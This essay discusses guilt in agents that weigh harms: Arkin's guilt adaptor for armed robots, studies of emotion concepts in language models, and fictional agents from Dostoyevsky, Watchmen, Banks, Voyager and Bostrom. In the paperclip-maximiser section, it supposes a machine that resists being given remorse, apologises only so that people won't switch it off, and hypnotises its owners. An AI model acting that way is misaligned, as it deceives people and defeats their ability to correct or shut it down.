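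The guilt variable rises if human operators criticise the robot, or if its own assessment shows that an attack did more damage than it predicted. The system counts friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and civilian casualties or damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allows. It gives each a weight, adds them up, and multiplies the total by a factor that is lower for more important missions.

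As the robot's guilt value rises, it loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a maximum set by the designer or commander, the robot loses all of them and can only do jobs such as reconnaissance. The value can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the system.

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor in a computer simulation. In the scenario they describe, a robot helicopter carrying guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian harm. The blast kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The system calculates the increase in guilt as

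0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 is the number of civilian deaths. The 50 and 25 are the weights for one step of civilian casualties and one step of building damage beyond the allowed level. A second attack with the same results would bring the total to 115.5, above the maximum of 100, and disable every weapon. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily and intended the test only as a proof of concept. The test shows that the program can follow its rules, but not that a real robot could recognise civilians or assess the damage it had done.

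Like Battigalli and Dufwenberg's term, the adaptor measures harm against an expectation, but the expectation is the robot's own. If the robot had predicted the same damage and the mission had allowed it, the two deaths would have added at most 1.5 to its guilt value. Such a small increase for killing two people as planned is very unlike what Jim feels.

The adaptor also works differently from a term in a utility function. The builder weighs his guilt against what he would save, and his guilt can prompt him to make amends. The robot's guilt is a number that affects its choices by removing options, and the robot can do nothing to lower it. A maximiser with the same restrictions would choose the best remaining option.

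The restrictions are a sensible precaution, because a robot that has misjudged one explosion may misjudge the next. But the same misjudgement adds less guilt on an important mission, even though it is equally good evidence that the robot's estimates are unreliable. The smaller increase makes sense only if disarming the robot is judged to have worse consequences on such a mission.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses "machine guilt" for an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its picture of the world after a mistake. The adaptor doesn't meet this definition, since disabling a bomb doesn't improve the robot's next estimate of a blast, but an email filter that adjusts itself after misfiling a message seems to. Arkin and colleagues deny that their robot has any internal sense of guilt like a human's.

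### Guilt in language models

Large language models often apologise for mistakes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that a model may develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology, including these representations, because training pushes it to act like a character with human-like traits.

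A representation of guilt could help a model write about a guilty character or recognise guilt in a user's message. A novelist needs the concept for the same reasons and can use it without feeling guilty.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how sharply people and language models separate pairs of emotions, using features such as how pleasant a situation is and who is responsible for it. The table gives some of the scores, with higher numbers meaning sharper separation.

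| Emotions | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and shame | 0.55 | 0.63 (o4-mini), 0.70 (DeepSeek R1), 0.83 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Guilt and sadness | 0.68 | 0.97 (QwQ 32B) |
| Guilt and surprise | 0.85 | 0.98 (GPT-5.6 Luna), 1.00 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

For people, guilt overlaps heavily with shame and often resembles sadness. The models distinguish these emotions more clearly. QwQ 32B separates guilt from sadness mainly by whether the person was responsible, which is close to a textbook definition. But these scores measure how a model uses the concept of guilt, so a model could score highly without entering any guilt-like state after its own mistakes.

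To find such a state, researchers could have a model delete a user's file by mistake, and compare this with a case where it reads that another program deleted the file. A guilt-like state should be stronger in the first case. If researchers strengthen the state artificially, the model should also become more likely to admit the mistake or try to recover the file. Even then, the result would only show what the state does. A short program could pass the same test by adding 1 to a counter whenever it deleted the wrong file, and offering to restore the file whenever the counter was above zero.

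## How fiction has portrayed agents who calculate harm

A novelist can decide what a character feels, while nobody can yet tell what a language model feels, if it feels anything. Several authors have imagined agents who conclude that a harm is worth causing, cause it, and then have to live with it. Their stories reflect what they found plausible or frightening, and aren't evidence about real agents. But the stories continue after the choice is made, whereas Williams's story about Jim stops at the moment of choice.

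### A murderer's arithmetic

In Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment* (1866), Raskolnikov, a poor former student, overhears another student argue to an officer that someone could kill a rich, cruel old pawnbroker and use her money to save whole families from ruin. The student calls one death in exchange for a hundred lives "simple arithmetic". The officer asks if he would kill her himself. The student says of course not, he is only talking about what would be just. The officer replies that if he wouldn't do it himself, there is no justice in it.

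Raskolnikov has been thinking the same way, and he kills the pawnbroker with an axe. Her half-sister Lizaveta comes home unexpectedly, so he kills her as well. By the student's reasoning, two deaths would still seem justified if they saved a hundred lives. But Raskolnikov saves nobody. He hides the old woman's purse under a stone without looking inside, and never spends any of the 317 roubles in it. If he killed her to help other people, he had as much reason as before to use the money, because leaving it hidden couldn't bring either woman back.

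In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov later tells Sonia, a young woman who has turned to prostitution to feed her family, that he committed the murder to find out whether he was an extraordinary man, like Napoleon, with the right to step over ordinary moral limits. He says he didn't do it for the money or to benefit mankind. He fails his test of himself, falling ill, fainting at the police station and eventually confessing.

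In the epilogue of *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov does not see his collapse as proof that his calculation was wrong. Less than a year into an eight-year sentence in Siberia, he searches his past for some terrible fault and finds only a blunder that could have happened to anyone. He reasons that other men who shed blood were right because they succeeded, and that his only crime was to fail and confess. He feels no repentance, though he would be glad to.

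This changes only in the last pages, when Raskolnikov weeps at Sonia's feet and Dostoyevsky writes that life had "stepped into the place of theory". Raskolnikov has stopped thinking in terms of the student's sum, though nobody has found a mistake in it, and it's hard to imagine him killing anyone again. His change is a weak reply to the student, because love or exhaustion can make someone drop a sound argument as easily as a bad one.

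The novel makes a better case against the way Raskolnikov predicts his own reactions, because he ignores good evidence of how killing would affect him. He believes that criminals give themselves away because their reason and willpower fail, as if from a disease. He assumes this won't happen to him because what he is planning is "not a crime". Yet shortly before the murder, he dreams that he is a child watching peasants beat a mare to death, and he wakes so horrified that he gives up the plan for a while.

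### Guilt as a price worth paying

In *Watchmen*, the comic by Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons (1986–87), Adrian Veidt is a retired superhero, known as Ozymandias, who believes that the United States and the Soviet Union are about to destroy the world. He fakes an alien attack that kills half of New York so that the two countries will unite against a common enemy. He explains his plan to the other heroes thirty-five minutes after carrying it out, when they can no longer stop him.

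Mann, in *Great Power and Great Responsibility*, classifies Veidt as an act-utilitarian. Suppose the attack kills 3 million people and a nuclear war would kill 3 billion. The attack would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of war by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a maximiser would have to compare the attack with every other way of lowering that chance, not only with doing nothing. Veidt is extremely rich and supposedly the cleverest man in the world, so he probably had other options.

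The plan works, at least at first. Veidt tells Dr Manhattan, a superhuman who can see much of his own future, that he has made himself feel every death. He starts to describe a recurring nightmare, then says it isn't significant. LitCharts' *Adrian Veidt (Ozymandias)* reproduces the exchange that follows, in which Veidt asks, "I did the right thing, didn't I? It all worked out in the end," and Dr Manhattan answers that nothing ever ends.

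In decision-tree terms, Dr Manhattan's answer is that Veidt's path never reaches a terminal node. In the last panel, a newspaper employee is about to pick up the journal of Rorschach, another masked hero, which could still expose the hoax. LitCharts' *Moralist vs. Utilitarian Ethics* takes this as a sign that Moore and Gibbons meant to leave the moral question open. If the peace collapses, Veidt will have been wrong by actual results, but he could still have been right by expected results, provided he gave enough weight to the risk of discovery.

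Veidt shows no sign that he would act differently a second time. His guilt makes him want Dr Manhattan's approval, but it doesn't lead him to confess, make amends or change his plans.

The other heroes must then decide whether to expose Veidt, and most of them reason as the man with the boat should. The people in New York are dead whatever anyone does now, and exposing Veidt would only bring back the danger of war, so they agree to keep quiet. Rorschach refuses to compromise, and Dr Manhattan kills him to protect the secret. Mann thinks that, in purely ethical terms, Rorschach is the hero of the story despite his politics. Someone who agrees with Mann has to accept that Rorschach would risk billions of lives so that people could know the truth about the dead.

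Iain M. Banks gives similar memories to a much kinder character in *Look to Windward* (2000). The novel belongs to a series about the Culture, a rich interstellar society that relies on artificial intelligences called Minds. One of them, the Hub, looks after the fifty billion people of Masaq', an enormous ring-shaped habitat. According to the podcast Classic SF with Andy Johnson, the Hub was once the Mind of a warship called *Lasting Damage*, which had a traumatic time in the Culture's war against the Idirans. A Kirkus review reprinted on ICPL's library catalogue page for the novel describes the Hub's "everlasting anguish" over the deaths it caused.

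Some of the dead had refused to leave habitats that the ship destroyed to keep them out of enemy hands. The Hub deliberately watched them die, in far more detail than a human could take in. It grieves for them and doesn't ask anyone to tell it that it was right, but it doesn't take back the military reasoning, so it would presumably make the same choice in the same war.

The Hub's guilt affects how it acts. *Look to Windward was published in 2000*, a page on Banks's official website, explains that the war also destroyed two suns and billions of lives, and that light from the first explosion reaches Masaq' eight hundred years later. The Hub marks the time between the arrival of the first light and the second as a period of mourning, and has a composer write a symphony for when the second arrives.

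Banks contrasts this with another way of remembering the dead. The Culture's Minds had interfered in the politics of another species, the Chelgrians, to weaken their caste system, and accidentally started a civil war. Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) explains that the powers that control the Chelgrian heaven won't admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. A grieving widower, Major Quilan, is sent to destroy the Hub, which would kill some five billion people, about a tenth of those on Masaq'.

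The Chelgrians take Kelly's idea of redemption to an alarming extreme, because each past death gives them a reason to cause another. If they believe that the killing will let their dead into heaven, they may even be maximising correctly. The Hub also has an obligation to its dead, but it meets that obligation by remembering them.

The Hub discovers the plot, and nobody on Masaq' dies in the attack. It then chooses to die with Quilan as the second light arrives. Other Minds can take over its work, so its death needn't leave the inhabitants worse off. But an agent that cared only about their welfare would have no particular reason to die, so the Hub must also give some weight to its own pain, or to ending its life in a way that fits what it did.

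### A doctor who can't stop recalculating

The Hub chooses to keep its memories, but in "Latent Image", a 1999 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, the crew take that choice away from the ship's holographic Doctor. The Doctor, a computer program the crew originally used only in emergencies, has become their full-time physician and developed a personality.

Keith DeCandido's review, *Latent Image* (2021), gives the full story. During a routine examination, the Doctor finds traces of an operation on Ensign Harry Kim that only he could have performed, but he has no memory of it. He learns that Captain Janeway had his memory altered eighteen months earlier. An alien had shot Kim and another young officer, Ahni Jetal, and both needed the same operation at once. The Doctor had time to save only one. He saved Kim, his friend, and Jetal died.

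The Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* is programmed to treat whichever patient has the better chance of survival. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2017) quotes the question he can't resolve, which is what to do if the chances are equal. This is easy for an outcome-maximising agent. Suppose each patient has a 90% chance of surviving with treatment and none without it. Operating on either saves 0.9 lives on average, so the agent may pick either. Breaking the tie in favour of a friend makes the outcome no worse, just as choosing a $5 TV dinner over an identical one that cost less makes the meal no worse.

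A tie doesn't show how much the friendship counted, however, and this seems to be what torments him. The friendship may only have broken the tie, or he may have valued Kim's life at 1.1 and Jetal's at 1. In that case, operating on Kim was worth 0.99 to him, and he would have let Jetal die even if her chance of survival had been 98%. He would have made the same choice either way, so he can't tell which kind of doctor he is by going over what he did.

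One commenter under DeCandido's review thinks the Doctor's program should have included a random number generator for ties, so that Jetal would have had an equal chance and the Doctor wouldn't have had to wonder about his motives. Another argues that saving Kim was right because he mattered more to the running of the ship. DeCandido replies that both were ensigns and probably about equally important. The m0vie blog grants that the writers had to invent a very specific alien weapon to make the chances exactly equal.

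After Jetal's death, the Doctor had a breakdown in the ship's dining hall, repeating the details of his decision and throwing fruit. The m0vie blog compares this to an infinite loop in a program, with the Doctor trying to debug his own morality. Janeway also treated the breakdown as a fault. The ship had no other doctor, and she told him that she had erased his memory for his own benefit and the crew's welfare.

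Erasing the Doctor's memory has the same effect as the pill that would have let the builder forget the hedge. It solves the problem if the only thing wrong is that he is suffering and can't work, but it also erases evidence that he might favour his friends. He went on treating patients for eighteen months without knowing this.

Janeway changes her mind after talking with Seven of Nine, a crew member who is partly machine. Janeway has compared the Doctor to a replicator, the device that makes the crew's meals, and Seven asks whether she too might one day be abandoned. Janeway restores the Doctor's memories and has someone sit with him day and night. Two weeks later he still has no answer. In the final scene, which a viewer transcribed for MetaFilter's *Star Trek* (2017), he tells Janeway that there are too many possibilities and it is "impossible to choose", so he can't say whether he chose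 rightly or what he would do next time.

Then the Doctor notices that Janeway has a fever. He breaks off and sends her to bed, because he doesn't want to be responsible for any more suffering. His guilt is finally about something he can still affect. Joe Menosky, one of the writers, preferred his original ending, in which Janeway falls asleep and the Doctor lets her sleep and starts to read. In that version, he would have had no patient to bring him out of the loop.

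### An agent with nothing to be sorry for

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) describes a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal is deliberately dull. Nobody would feel strongly about paperclips, so the example shows that even a harmless-looking goal could lead to disaster.

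Bostrom doesn't discuss remorse, but he argues that an agent judges every option by its current goal. This suggests that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to be given remorse if caring about people would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and would resist anyone who tried to force the change. Bostrom adds that this may not hold for humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no single top goal. Raskolnikov would be a good example of such a person.

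Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could have a kind of regret. If it built a factory on unstable ground and lost a billion paperclips, it could work out the shortfall and survey the next site more carefully. If apologising to people kept them from switching it off, it would apologise. But those people's deaths would matter to it only if they affected production. Bostrom leaves open whether it would have any inner life.

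Maximising does not by itself make an agent remorseless. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's machine has no remorse about people because he gave it a goal that leaves them out. If its goal included human lives, it would at least have something to regret, even with the same decision rule.

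In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player acts as a machine that makes paperclips. The player begins by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then buys wire, sets prices and automates production. The machine earns more trust from its human owners by curing cancer and bringing about world peace. Then it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and the part of the screen that showed customers and money disappears. Lantz never tells the player what happened to the people, who had appeared only as demand for paperclips.

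Lantz's game includes mourning only as something the player can buy. Late in the game, the player sends out self-copying probes, and some of the copies stop caring about paperclips and fight the rest. The player can buy a monument to those who died in this war, or a lament for the heroes of a battle. Both earn "honour" points, which the player can spend on better probes.

At the end, the rebels offer the machine exile in a new universe. If the player refuses, the machine takes apart its own probes, factories and memory to make the last few paperclips. Players may feel uneasy about this, but the machine shows no unease.

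### Which of them are still maximising

| Agent | Does it think it chose rightly? | Would it do the same again? | What does its guilt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raskolnikov | Yes, until the last pages | Almost certainly not | He confesses, and later abandons his theory |
| Veidt | Yes, but he wants someone to agree | Yes | Nothing he does |
| The Hub | Apparently | Presumably | It mourns in public and ends its own life |
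| The Doctor | He can't tell | He can't tell | He stops working, then turns to a new patient |
| The paperclip maximiser | Yes, by its own standard | Yes | It has none |

The paperclip maximiser and Veidt are the clearest maximisers, and guilt never changes what either of them decides. Veidt's wish for approval may suggest that he cares about something besides the number of lives saved, but he never saves fewer lives to get it. The Hub can also be a maximiser if its utility function is history-based and includes its duties to the dead as well as the welfare of the living.

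Moore and Banks both let an agent feel terrible about an act that it would repeat. This is close to what philosophers call moral residue, and it doesn't conflict with maximising, because the feeling doesn't reverse the choice. The feeling could also work like the guilt term that economists add to a utility function. Veidt could have expected the nightmares, included them in his calculation, and decided that they were a small harm compared with the war he would prevent.

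Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov and the Doctor in *Voyager* are both surprised by their guilt. Each begins with a simple calculation, Raskolnikov weighing money and lives and the Doctor comparing chances of survival, and then discovers that he cares about something he left out. Raskolnikov has a conscience that he thought he could do without, while the Doctor has a friend but believes that friendship shouldn't decide who lives.

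One could still describe either of them as a maximiser who was mistaken about his own utility function. This is fairly plausible for the Doctor, who might have valued Kim's life more highly all along and found out only when he had to choose. It works less well for Raskolnikov, because his values seem to change in Siberia, and before that he was too inconsistent for one ranking of outcomes to fit everything he did.
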